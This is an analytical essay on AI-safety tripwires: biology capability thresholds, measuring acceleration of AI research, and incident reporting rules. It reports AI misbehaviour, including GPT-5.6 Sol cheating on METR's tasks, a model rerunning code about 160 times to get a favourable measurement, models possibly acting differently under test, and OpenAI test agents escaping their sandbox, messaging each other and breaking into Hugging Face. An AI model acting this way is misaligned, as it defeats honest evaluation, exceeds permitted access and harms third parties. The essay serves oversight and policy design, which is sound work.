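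In one sense the tripwire worked, because the filters were in place before anyone had shown that a model could help a novice build a weapon. The actual condition had become that tests could no longer rule out this ability, and a developer can observe that. The condition also left a safety margin, since rule-out tests are easier than the real task. Anthropic found the safeguards feasible at reasonable cost, so a false alarm was tolerable.

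But Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would produce evidence it could use to convince other companies and governments to act. Instead the evidence was uncertain, which in Anthropic's own assessment made "a weak external case" for action across the industry. This matters more as safeguards get more expensive. A company can install filters because it suspects a model is dangerous, but it would struggle to justify a long pause to its investors, or to persuade rivals to join one, on the grounds that some tests had become too easy.

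Precautionary activation is therefore a reasonable answer to saturation when the safeguard is not too burdensome, and companies should write it into their commitments as the rule. A pause still requires a test that a dangerous model would pass and a harmless one would fail. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* proposes a trial in which non-experts get $50,000, something like a garage laboratory and perhaps three months to make a fairly harmless virus from start to finish, half of them with AI. It leaves open whether 5 percent of them succeeding would be frightening enough, or whether it would take 50 percent. One reader objected that the need for hands-on skill offers little protection anyway, since many people have worked in a laboratory and some could be persuaded to teach. Such a trial would also need many more people than the 153 in the study by Hong and colleagues if success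 stayed rare.

### The dispute over novel weapons

Anthropic's higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons. Doubt has had the opposite effect here. Anthropic has judged that the threshold has not been crossed, but has added safeguards voluntarily.

Under Anthropic's April definition, a model had CB-2 capabilities if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, make and use weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic acknowledged that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave such help because they made these teams more productive in general. It said that this was not the risk it had in mind and that it would probably revise the wording.

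By June it had done so. A model now crosses CB-2 if it can stand in for the scarce experts whose absence is the main barrier to developing new weapons. Such a model would let a well-resourced team do all the work, from design to release, that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was close to this threshold but below it, mainly because its original ideas were weak and its strategic judgement was poor. It often carried out plans despite having detected flaws in them. The conclusion was "much less clear" than for earlier models.

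The change has a reasonable defence. An older version of the policy described raising a team of junior biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state programme, so the new wording is close to an earlier intention. The new wording also drops the comparison with COVID-19, which makes the threshold easier to cross in that respect. And a threshold that every recent model meets would not help distinguish them.

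Even so, Anthropic rewrote the condition after conceding that a model literally met it, and the new wording made a difference. In June the company thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". That seems to meet the April standard of significant help to expert-backed teams, unless the resulting weapons would be less destructive than that standard required.

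Anthropic nevertheless added filters that restrict advanced biology research in the general release of the model, and it is giving vetted users access to the full capabilities. But because it acted voluntarily, it could also choose which safeguards to add. It kept its security controls at their existing level, although it judged that a highly capable state attacker who made a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of reaching the unprotected biology capabilities, for example by stealing the weights.

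In September, Anthropic again found that a model, this time Mythos 5.1, had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, and it kept the expanded filters. The public evidence makes that conclusion likely. Biology experts gave the model a median score of 2 out of 4 for the help it provided, and none gave it the top score, which means help comparable to a world-leading expert's. But the conclusion depends heavily on a few people's impressions. Of three chemistry experts, two thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and one gave it zero. Outside firms helped run the exercises, and METR tested the model for the determination on automated research. But the system card contains no outside organisation's verdict on the biology determination. When a company's judgement is this close and subjective, someone without a stake in the release should check it.

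Anthropic has since released Claude Mythos 5.2, and acknowledges on the model's page that models as capable as Mythos Preview could be misused to create dangerous weapons.

### Intermediate warning levels

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* identifies a bias in any threshold defined by a complete weapon. A company can conclude that a model has not crossed the threshold by pointing to one missing or uncertain step, but to conclude that it has, the company needs evidence covering nearly the whole process, which it cannot ethically collect. Honest evaluators will therefore lean towards "not crossed". The paper proposes keeping the high thresholds and adding lower levels, each with its own safeguards. These would be based on things a company can measure, such as how quickly people finish a task in an uplift trial and how much a human has to correct the model.

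This resembles the precursory capabilities that Pistillo and Stix proposed, but it measures what people achieve with the model as well as what the model can do alone. Anthropic already collects suitable data. A warning level might limit a model's advanced biology help to vetted users if generalists using the model match specialists in a blindly graded exercise. The June crop exercise would have triggered this rule, and the September one arguably would have too. Anthropic imposed roughly that safeguard anyway, but the rule would have required it to do so and to have evidence before lifting the safeguard.

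A rule like this works only if developers repeat the same test for each model. Anthropic's June and September evaluations did not include the April exercise in writing a virus procedure, so outsiders cannot tell whether newer models have brought the average below 1.8 critical errors. Results from small exercises are also noisy, so a warning level could switch on for one model and off for the next by chance. The simplest solution is to keep the safeguard on until a larger trial justifies removing it. That would cause more false alarms, so the lower levels should carry less burdensome safeguards.

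### Why readings come out late or too low

A failed test is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. Getting a model's best performance, called *elicitation*, takes skill, tools and computing power. In the first row of the table of test results, a dangerous model fails 1 percent of the time, and a model that fails has a 0.1 percent chance of being dangerous. If poor elicitation made a dangerous model fail 20 percent of the time, that chance would be 2.7 percent, about twenty times as high.

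The September evaluations show how this can happen. Anthropic ran its expert sessions on an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 trained without the usual refusals. It suspects that some of the weaknesses it counted as evidence against CB-2 were worse in that version than in the released one, so it modestly reduced its confidence. The model normally had two hours of tool use and one million tokens for a task about designing RNA sequences. It improved on every measure when Anthropic gave it a day, two million tokens and reports from earlier attempts, advantages that a patient attacker would also have.

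Models can also recognise that they are being tested. A model that behaves differently under test could appear less capable or better behaved than it is. Testers can look for signs of this, but a test meant to rule out a dangerous capability is much less useful if they are unsure whether the model performed as well as it could.

Outside evaluators often lack the time to investigate. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers were getting days with a model before release, down from weeks. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limits. Good test material can also be expensive. One evaluation company would have to buy unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, to build the harder cyber test a client wanted. Companies give access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on" their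 good side, Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios. A company that writes a test into its commitment should therefore also promise the testers enough time and computing power to run it, and delay the release if they do not get them.

### The failed measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but could not get a usable result because the model cheated on the tasks. METR detected cheating more often than with any public model it had evaluated. Limited access was not the main obstacle, since OpenAI had given METR access to the model's raw reasoning and to a version without safeguards.

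The result depended on how METR scored the cheating, as R&D World reported:

| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these numbers "a robust measurement" of the model's capabilities, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If the trigger had been set at 20 hours, the safeguards would have stayed off under the usual rule but come on under either of the others.

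Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a benchmark that ranks models by the work they can do. It is risky for a safety trigger, because the tester does not know whether the model could have completed the task honestly. Counting it as success is also wrong, since finding a loophole is not the skill the test is meant to measure. A commitment should treat a result affected by cheating as failing to rule out that the model has reached the threshold, and apply the safeguards until someone gets a better result. METR published its report, though OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve it first.

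### Can benchmarks still set an upper bound?

These problems have led some evaluators to argue that benchmark scores can no longer show that a frontier model is safe. One reason is that hard benchmarks take a lot of expert time to build. If a model becomes dangerous once it can do tasks that take an expert 40 hours, a tester might want 40 such tasks, each timed on two people. That would take 3,200 hours of expert work before any model is tested, and models keep improving while the tester builds the benchmark. The argument has already largely prevailed for tests of AI research ability, since Anthropic no longer relies on its research tasks to show that models are below its threshold.

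Hard tests can still work for a while. AISI's hardest cyber range set an upper bound on GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber capabilities, at least with the elicitation AISI used, but not on GPT-6 Astra's. A bound that lasts for one generation of models is useful if the developer has the next test ready, but it gives little warning.

Anthropic instead replies that AI models tend to do worse in real work than on well-defined tests. The wet-lab trial supports this, and the gap is a good reason not to treat a high benchmark score as proof of danger. But the gap cannot replace an upper bound, because nobody knows how large it will be for the next model, and better tools or more experienced users could narrow it.

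Uplift trials measure the gap directly. Their results would come sooner if a laboratory ran a standing programme, with new groups of novices and the newest models every few months, instead of designing each study from scratch. Expert judgement is faster still, but Anthropic describes staff reports of a model's strengths as "inherently subjective". Outside assessors with access to a company's internal evidence could make such judgements more credible, if the company cannot withdraw their access because it dislikes their conclusions.

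Benchmarks remain useful for developers well behind the frontier, whose models may still clearly fail a good biology test even after serious elicitation.

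## Using the pace of AI progress as a trigger

Biology tests measure what one model can do for one user. That approach works less well for automated AI research, where the danger is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The loop can start before any model can replace a researcher, so Anthropic also tracks how fast its models improve and treats a doubling of that pace as a tripwire. It wants the tripwire to trigger early in the loop, before progress becomes extremely fast.

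### What counts as a doubling

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still the latest version in early November. It gives two ways to cross the threshold for automated AI research. The first is that the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to observe or expect twice the normal rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. It must also be plausible that much of the doubling comes from automated research or engineering rather than extra staff or computing power, and the trend must seem likely to bring even more acceleration if it continues.

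The policy's example of a doubling starts from a year in which a developer uses three times as much computing power and its algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling that pace means fitting two such years into one, for a scaleup of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. If computing power still only triples, the algorithms, the part researchers control, would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one.

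Readers of the February version could not tell whether "doubling" referred to capabilities or to researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant capabilities.

The baseline is also demanding, because progress has to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. If growth in computing power slowed so that progress without AI would fall to 70 percent of its historical pace, and AI then doubled it to 140 percent, the tripwire would not be crossed. This rule prevents some false alarms but misses a feedback loop that begins while other inputs are slowing down.

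### From benchmark scores to a slope ratio

In the April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced a measure of pace adapted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI publishes. It works in four steps:

1. Collect benchmark scores. Anthropic used about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. No model needs to have taken every test.
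2. Put models and benchmarks on one scale using item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers.
3. Plot Anthropic's models by date, keeping only those that beat every earlier one.
4. Choose a breakpoint, fit one straight line to the models before it and another to those after it, and divide the later slope by the earlier one. The result is the *slope ratio*.

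The standard formula in the second step gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. The model's expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. For example, if the difficulty is 150 and the steepness is 0.1, a model at 160 should score 73 percent, one at 180 should score 95 percent, and one at 190 should score 98 percent. Ten points of capability change the score a lot in the middle of the range and hardly at all at the top. The computer fits all the capabilities and difficulties together, so a new model's place on the scale depends mainly on the few benchmarks that are still hard for it.

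The index keeps working as tests saturate only if someone keeps adding harder ones. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so the model's score was quite uncertain. A single index can also make it hard to see which skills are improving.

The slope ratio for Mythos Preview was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of the three previous models served as the breakpoint. The choice can matter this much when progress speeds up shortly before the latest score. In a made-up example, an index has been rising by 13.6 points a year, then rises 15 points in ten months and 10 more in the next two. The later slope is 25 points a year if the breakpoint is a year back, for a ratio of 1.8, and 60 points a year if it is two months back, for a ratio of 4.4. If the newest model's score was 3 points too high, the correct ratios are 1.6 and 3.1.

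Anthropic checked the result by removing groups of benchmarks and models. It also recalculated the index using only the data available at each past release, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. The upward bend remained, but its size varied a lot. Anthropic was most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks.

Anthropic uses the slope ratio to rule out acceleration caused by AI. If progress has not sped up, AI is presumably not speeding it up, though a slowdown in other inputs could mask the effect, as in the baseline example. In April, progress had sped up, so Anthropic could not use the ratio to rule this out and needed other grounds for concluding that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold.

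### The survey of 18 staff

The most important of those grounds was a judgement by the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic had used the model heavily in its daily work, and the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. For instance, it had rerun identical code about 160 times to get a favourable measurement by chance.

Anthropic also surveyed 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50 percent chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it did not do so this time.

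Even if the 18 were a random sample of staff, one positive answer would be compatible with anything from under 1 percent to about 27 percent of staff holding that view. A count of opinions is also only useful if the respondents agree on what replacing a colleague means. Follow-up conversations help establish this, but if a company holds them only with people who gave worrying answers, the count can only go down.

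METR had already criticised a similar survey in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6. It thought the results provided little evidence about overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated. Anthropic's summary had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR asked for a bigger sample, finer answer options, different framing, and other evidence to serve as "more leading indicators of AI progress".

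METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but largely because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, partly because the report "relies substantially on non-public evidence", including Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*).

METR also objected that the February report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating it fully. In April, Anthropic considered this possibility but called it "unlikely by default". By November, Anthropic had decided that it met the threshold through acceleration, even though its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to replacing its research staff. The survey had asked about replacement, so it did not measure the acceleration that met the threshold.

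### Anthropic's four reasons

Anthropic gave four reasons why the bend in the trend did not mean that AI had doubled the pace of progress.

Anthropic had interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they said that the AI models of the time had given them no significant help. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to substantiate in public because the details of the research are sensitive. Later assessments mostly support Anthropic's explanation. In August, the company was still fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, and Cotra, summarising METR's October assessment, also allows that the pace may first have picked up for a mix of reasons. But by August, Anthropic also believed that its models were "a key factor" in keeping progress fast. The causes of fast progress can change while the pace stays the same,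 so a company has to reassess them even when the slope is steady.

Anthropic also argued, "The measurement looks backward; the threshold looks forward." The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the work that produced it, so any AI that helped was an earlier model. This accurately describes a lagging indicator, but it is a poor reason for reassurance. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that if weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, a stronger one should cause more. The same argument could also be used to dismiss concern about every new model, since the slope never includes the newest model's contribution.

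The fourth reason was that major research contributions credited to Mythos Preview in early reports had turned out to be smaller when Anthropic looked into them. Some apparent discoveries were cases of the model carrying out a human's plan well. Anthropic acknowledged that it had followed up on positive claims. This introduces a selection effect, because nobody was looking as hard for contributions that staff had missed. Anthropic also becomes surer of a contribution's size only with time, which is a problem for a measure meant to give early warning.

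### How much faster would researchers have to work?

Third, technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them, on average, about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. Anthropic took the figure seriously but calculated that overall progress would still be less than twice as fast, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Doubling the pace this way would take a productivity uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger", or about fortyfold.

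Redwood Research got a very different answer. Its model assumes that every member of staff does everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking, while computing power for experiments stays the same. Algorithms then improve by labour speed to the power of 0.55, which is about 2.15 times as fast. If algorithms account for two thirds of AI progress and bigger training runs for the rest, overall progress speeds up by

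2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

In this model, doubling the pace of AI progress takes only about a 5.3-fold speed-up of labour, so a true fourfold uplift would have put Anthropic close to its threshold in April. By Redwood's reading, a doubling would take about an eightfold speed-up in a model from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI timelines.

The disagreement comes down to how much labour matters compared with experiments and what share of progress comes from algorithms. For the first, Redwood finds exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. For the second, it assumes two thirds, while the ninefold example in Anthropic's policy implies a half. The table shows the labour speed-up needed to double the pace of progress under each combination.

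| Exponent on labour | Algorithms supply two thirds of progress | Algorithms supply half of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.7× | 4.8× |
| 0.55 | 5.3× | 7.4× |
| 0.3 | 21× | 39× |

Anthropic's fortyfold figure matches the one in the table that rests on the most reassuring assumptions. Anthropic may have reached it some other way, and Redwood asked the company to publish its model or let outsiders review it. But a trigger should not depend on the most reassuring of several plausible assumptions. Under the assumptions in the table's top left corner, a true fourfold uplift would already have more than doubled the pace.

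The survey result is ambiguous too. "Four times as productive" could mean that AI is as useful as having everyone work four times as fast, or as having four times as many staff. Extra staff would help much less, because four people seldom do in one day what one person does in four days. It could also mean that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, but that counts tasks nobody would have bothered with otherwise. Redwood's guess for the first meaning was only about 1.55-fold, which would speed up overall progress by about a fifth. The same survey answer could therefore come from a company near its threshold or one far below it.

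By autumn, informal staff estimates had risen to about twelvefold, according to Cotra. Cotra's own calculation suggests that doubling the pace of progress would require labour to speed up roughly tenfold. This is higher than Redwood's figure partly because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so labour has to keep speeding up just to hold the new pace. Cotra considers the estimate very uncertain. Still, the survey number that Anthropic thought needed to rise tenfold had tripled in about half a year, and the company said that it met the threshold soon afterwards.

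### How long an acceleration takes to show

Even a perfect index would take time to reveal a change of pace. Say the index normally rises by 13.6 points a year, and one day the pace doubles. The index then gains an extra 13.6 points a year over the old trend. If scores are uncertain by 5 points, nobody can distinguish the new trend from noise until the gap exceeds 5 points, which takes 5 / 13.6 of a year, or about 4.4 months. In general the delay in years is

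*m* / (*b* × (*r* − 1))

where *m* is the noise margin, *b* is the normal rise per year and *r* is the new pace as a multiple of the old one.

| True pace | Extra points per year | Delay before the change is visible |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times normal | 6.8 | 8.8 months |
| 2 times normal | 13.6 | 4.4 months |
| 3 times normal | 27.2 | 2.2 months |

Companies finish models at intervals, so the real delay is longer. If a company finishes a better model every three months, the first one to show clearly that the pace has doubled comes six months after the change. Running the tests and deciding takes another month, so the trigger fires after seven months, when the company has made as much progress as it would have made in 14 months at the old pace. If the safeguards then take six months to build, that figure reaches 26 months by the time they are ready.

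Distinguishing a doubling of the pace from a smaller acceleration is much harder than noticing that the pace has changed. A pace of 2 and a pace of 1.7 differ by only 4.1 points a year, so with the same margin it would take almost 15 months to tell them apart. A trigger set at exactly 2 therefore requires more precision than the index can provide in time.

One option is precautionary activation, as in biology. Under that rule, the pace half of the trigger would have fired in April, because the range from 1.86 to 4.3 includes 2. But every model that lands above the trend would also set off an alarm, which would take at least 4.4 months to clear if the jump was a fluke. Building more benchmarks at the level of the newest models is one way to reduce the noise margin, and halving that margin would halve every delay in the table.

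A company should also date each model by when its staff could first use it. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before it published the system card. If a company starts holding models back, an index that uses release dates will show progress slowing while research inside the company continues at the same pace.

### From August to November 2026

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called "Model 2". Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It based this on leading indicators, the kind of evidence METR had asked for in its review of the February report.

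*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less reassuring. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under 2. The company thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". With the noise margin from the example, it would take about 12 years to distinguish 1.97 from 2 on the capability index.

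Anthropic's position changed within about two weeks. In its first share prospectus, on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, Zinner reports. METR published its assessment on 5 November. On 9 November, Anthropic stated in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company declared the threshold met. These last two statements are compatible because only the one in the system card was about a single model.

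| Date in 2026 | Evidence | Estimated pace | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Slope ratio up to Mythos Preview | 1.86 to 4.3 | Not crossed |
| August | Leading indicators | Just under 2 | Not crossed |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | About 2 | Might be crossed soon |
| 10 November | Forecasts and overall pace | No figure given | Crossed |

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's uncertainty range ran from about 1.3 to 3. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop.) METR also thought that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, and found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Brinsa cautions that the finding most of METR's team supported was about well-specified tasks, which are easier for AI than most research. Accounts of the baseline also differ. Cotra uses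 only the previous year, while Mowshowitz gives a baseline that starts in March 2024. The choice of baseline affects the ratio as much as the recent data do.

The slope ratio hardly explains why Anthropic changed its mind. Mowshowitz puts it at about 1.9 in November, once the company's internal models are included, and at about 1.7 in an earlier system card. The lowest figure in April was 1.86, so the pace alone was at least as alarming then as in November. By November, Anthropic attributed the pace to AI rather than human research and was willing to count forecasts. The outcome therefore depended on evidence that is largely secret, rather than on the ratio, which companies can calculate from benchmark scores.

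METR writes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. This is a serious reason, since competitors could also use instructions for faster AI research. METR also notes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at public models can still argue that there was one jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Zinner adds that the filing does not name the future models or give the size or timing of the acceleration that Anthropic expects.

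Letting forecasts count toward the trigger means it can fire earlier, but a company can adjust a private forecast to get the result it wants. A commitment could limit this by requiring the company to give an outside reviewer its forecast, including predicted index scores and dates, before each training run. The trigger would fire if the forecast implied a doubling. If the company's forecasts were too low twice in a row, the reviewer's forecast would replace the company's.

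### Other measures of pace

A fixed threshold would avoid the dispute over baselines. A company would cross the tripwire if the index rose by, say, 27 points in any 12 months, rather than if it doubled its own past rate. Nobody would have to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI, which gets harder every year as the last period without AI's help becomes more distant. But a large purchase of chips could push a company over the threshold even if AI were not speeding up its research. For safety, this false alarm is tolerable because rapid progress leaves less time to prepare, whatever its cause.

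Algorithmic efficiency, the reduction in computing power needed to reach a given level of performance, is closer to what automated research would change. In the policy's example, algorithmic progress must triple for overall progress to double, so the change should stand out sooner in algorithmic efficiency if both measures are equally noisy. But estimating efficiency takes expensive experiments at several scales, and the results are the sort of information that companies keep from competitors, so an auditor with access could use this measure but the public could not.

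Spending is an even earlier indicator. A company knows each month how much computing power it gives to AI agents doing research and how much it pays human researchers, and an accountant can check both. If spending on the agents grows several times as fast as spending on people, the company is at least trying to automate its research. Spending doesn't show whether the attempt is succeeding, because returns diminish and doubling the pace of progress takes far more than double the effort. Anthropic makes the same point about doubling headcount. Spending is therefore better suited to triggering an investigation than a safeguard.

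Revenue is public, or nearly so, but it is further removed from research. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. Growth in the total sped up simply because Anthropic, which had been growing tenfold a year, became a larger part of it, while OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold. An industry-wide index of capabilities could mislead in the same way if a fast-improving company overtook a slower one.

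Companies can also count the code their staff produce. Kwa, of METR, has tried to use Anthropic's faster coding to estimate how much faster its researchers work, though some colleagues disagree with the method. If half of a researcher's time goes into other unavoidable work, even instant coding can only double what the researcher gets done. If code output more than doubles, that suggests either that the other work has sped up too, or that people are now testing ideas they would once have dismissed, in which case progress would increase much less than the amount of code.

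A better staff survey may be the easiest improvement, because staff notice a change while they are using a new model, before it has helped to build the next one. Redwood recommends asking employees how many times faster everyone would have to work without AI for them to be indifferent between that and the present situation. It would ask employees who understand the definition and have thought about it, and would prefer an outside body to run the survey the same way at every company. METR's doubts about calibration still apply, so the absolute number deserves little trust, but a rise from one quarter to the next is more trustworthy if the same people answer the same question.

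*Perplexity* is a candidate of a different kind, because it needs neither graders nor opinions. It measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* tokens, it is

e^(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*)

where each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Developers can compute this on unfinished models during training, at little cost. If they use text written after the training data ends, the model cannot have memorised it. And perplexity has no equivalent of a full score on a test, although some of any text is unpredictable, so it cannot fall for ever.

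Perplexity has serious limits as a trigger for automated research because much of a model's improvement now comes after the initial training. At that stage, a model can become a far better researcher while predicting ordinary text no better, or even slightly worse. Perplexity also depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so a rule covering several companies would have to convert the figures to a common unit such as bits per character. No one knows which perplexity corresponds to a doubled pace of research. A developer could still use perplexity as an early warning during the initial training. The developer's scaling laws predict how perplexity should fall during the run, and if it falls well below the prediction, the developer should run its full tests before the model is finished.

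## Using reported incidents as triggers

An *incident trigger* depends on what has already gone wrong, unlike measures of pace, which try to show what AI will soon be able to do. It fires when somebody reports an event of a defined kind, or when the number of reports reaches a set level. For example, a company might commit to pausing tests of its models' hacking skills if an AI agent (a model that works through a task by itself, using tools) gets out of the test environment, and to resuming them only after fixing the cause.

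An incident trigger inherently lags because something has to go wrong, or nearly go wrong, first. Somebody then has to notice it, trace it to an AI model, report it and act on the report. Each step takes time, and any of them can fail.

### Five delays in one breach

The breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, went through all of these steps in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with many of the usual safeguards switched off and no permitted route to the internet. Agents reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test answers. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

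| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents leave each other messages on an internal file service, and some reach the internet | A team at OpenAI notices, but the significance does not reach the people who later lead the response |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, which staff trace to the messages | On-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| 4–8 July | Heavy agent activity crashes the file service | OpenAI rebuilds the service and resumes its hacking tests |
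| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face stops the intrusion itself and discloses it on 16 July |
| 17 July | | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert reveals agents inside OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI starts stopping the tests and links its models to the breach |
| 21 July | | OpenAI discloses its part |

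*Occurrence* was quick here because OpenAI ran many agents, which had many chances to misbehave. Few people would try to build a biological weapon, so years could pass between a model becoming able to help and anyone succeeding. A year without incidents is therefore poor evidence of safety. Even if incidents happened at random three times a year on average, about one year in 20 would have none.

*Noticing* took about two weeks, since the first message dates from 12 May, but it can take much longer. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) highlights that one of Anthropic's classifiers, the automatic filters against misuse, had an eleven-month gap that the company had not noticed earlier.

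*Attribution* took nine days from the break-in, even though Hugging Face had announced that an AI agent was responsible. The alert that identified the source concerned OpenAI's own network, which the agents had continued to attack. If they had stopped after Hugging Face, OpenAI might have needed longer. This was an easy case because two companies that know AI well had detailed logs. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that traces of the lead-up to an incident are easily lost or overwritten by the time a provider hears of it, which is why the European Commission wants providers to keep records continuously. The doctors who first saw a disease outbreak would have no such logs.

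*Reporting* took a day, but the first report was incomplete. A week later, OpenAI (2026) added that its models had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts in other tests. The full technical report came out on 26 August.

Acting on the early signs took longest. The breach came roughly six weeks after the first observation and two weeks after the June alert. OpenAI already had a suitable safeguard. It used automatic monitors to read its models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had no rule requiring it to extend the monitoring to these tests once the early signs appeared.

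### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI locked away the unreleased research model that did most of the damage. The company also paused part of its training for two weeks, and in late August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. It now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training and tests where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the new controls increase the computing needed for parts of training by about 20 percent.

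The most useful change for a designer of tripwires is a form of precautionary activation. When monitoring raises an alert of the most severe kind, responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. Under this rule, staff on 27 June would have needed a reason to continue the test rather than a reason to stop it, provided the system had ranked the alert as severe, which it might not have done.

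It is unclear how much of this the breach caused. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and it was also preparing for Astra, a more capable model. Eight days later it described its measures as a response to the incident and, separately, to Astra. Incidents often speed up work that a company already knew it needed.

### What companies have to report

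California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires developers to report incidents. So does the reporting section of New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026, *Section 1422*), which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) also requires incident reports, but only from companies that sign the code.

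| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Theft of or tampering with model weights, or loss of control, that injures or kills; harm from a catastrophe as the law defines it; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | The same | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach; a death; serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment |
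| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Start of the clock | Discovery of the incident | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | Awareness that the model was involved |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority | The European AI Office |
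| Automatic safeguard | None | None | None |

ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that under the EU code, a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. This shortens the time spent on attribution, since a company cannot wait for proof. But all three reporting deadlines run only from when the company knows or believes that an incident has occurred, so none of them limits how long it takes to notice one.

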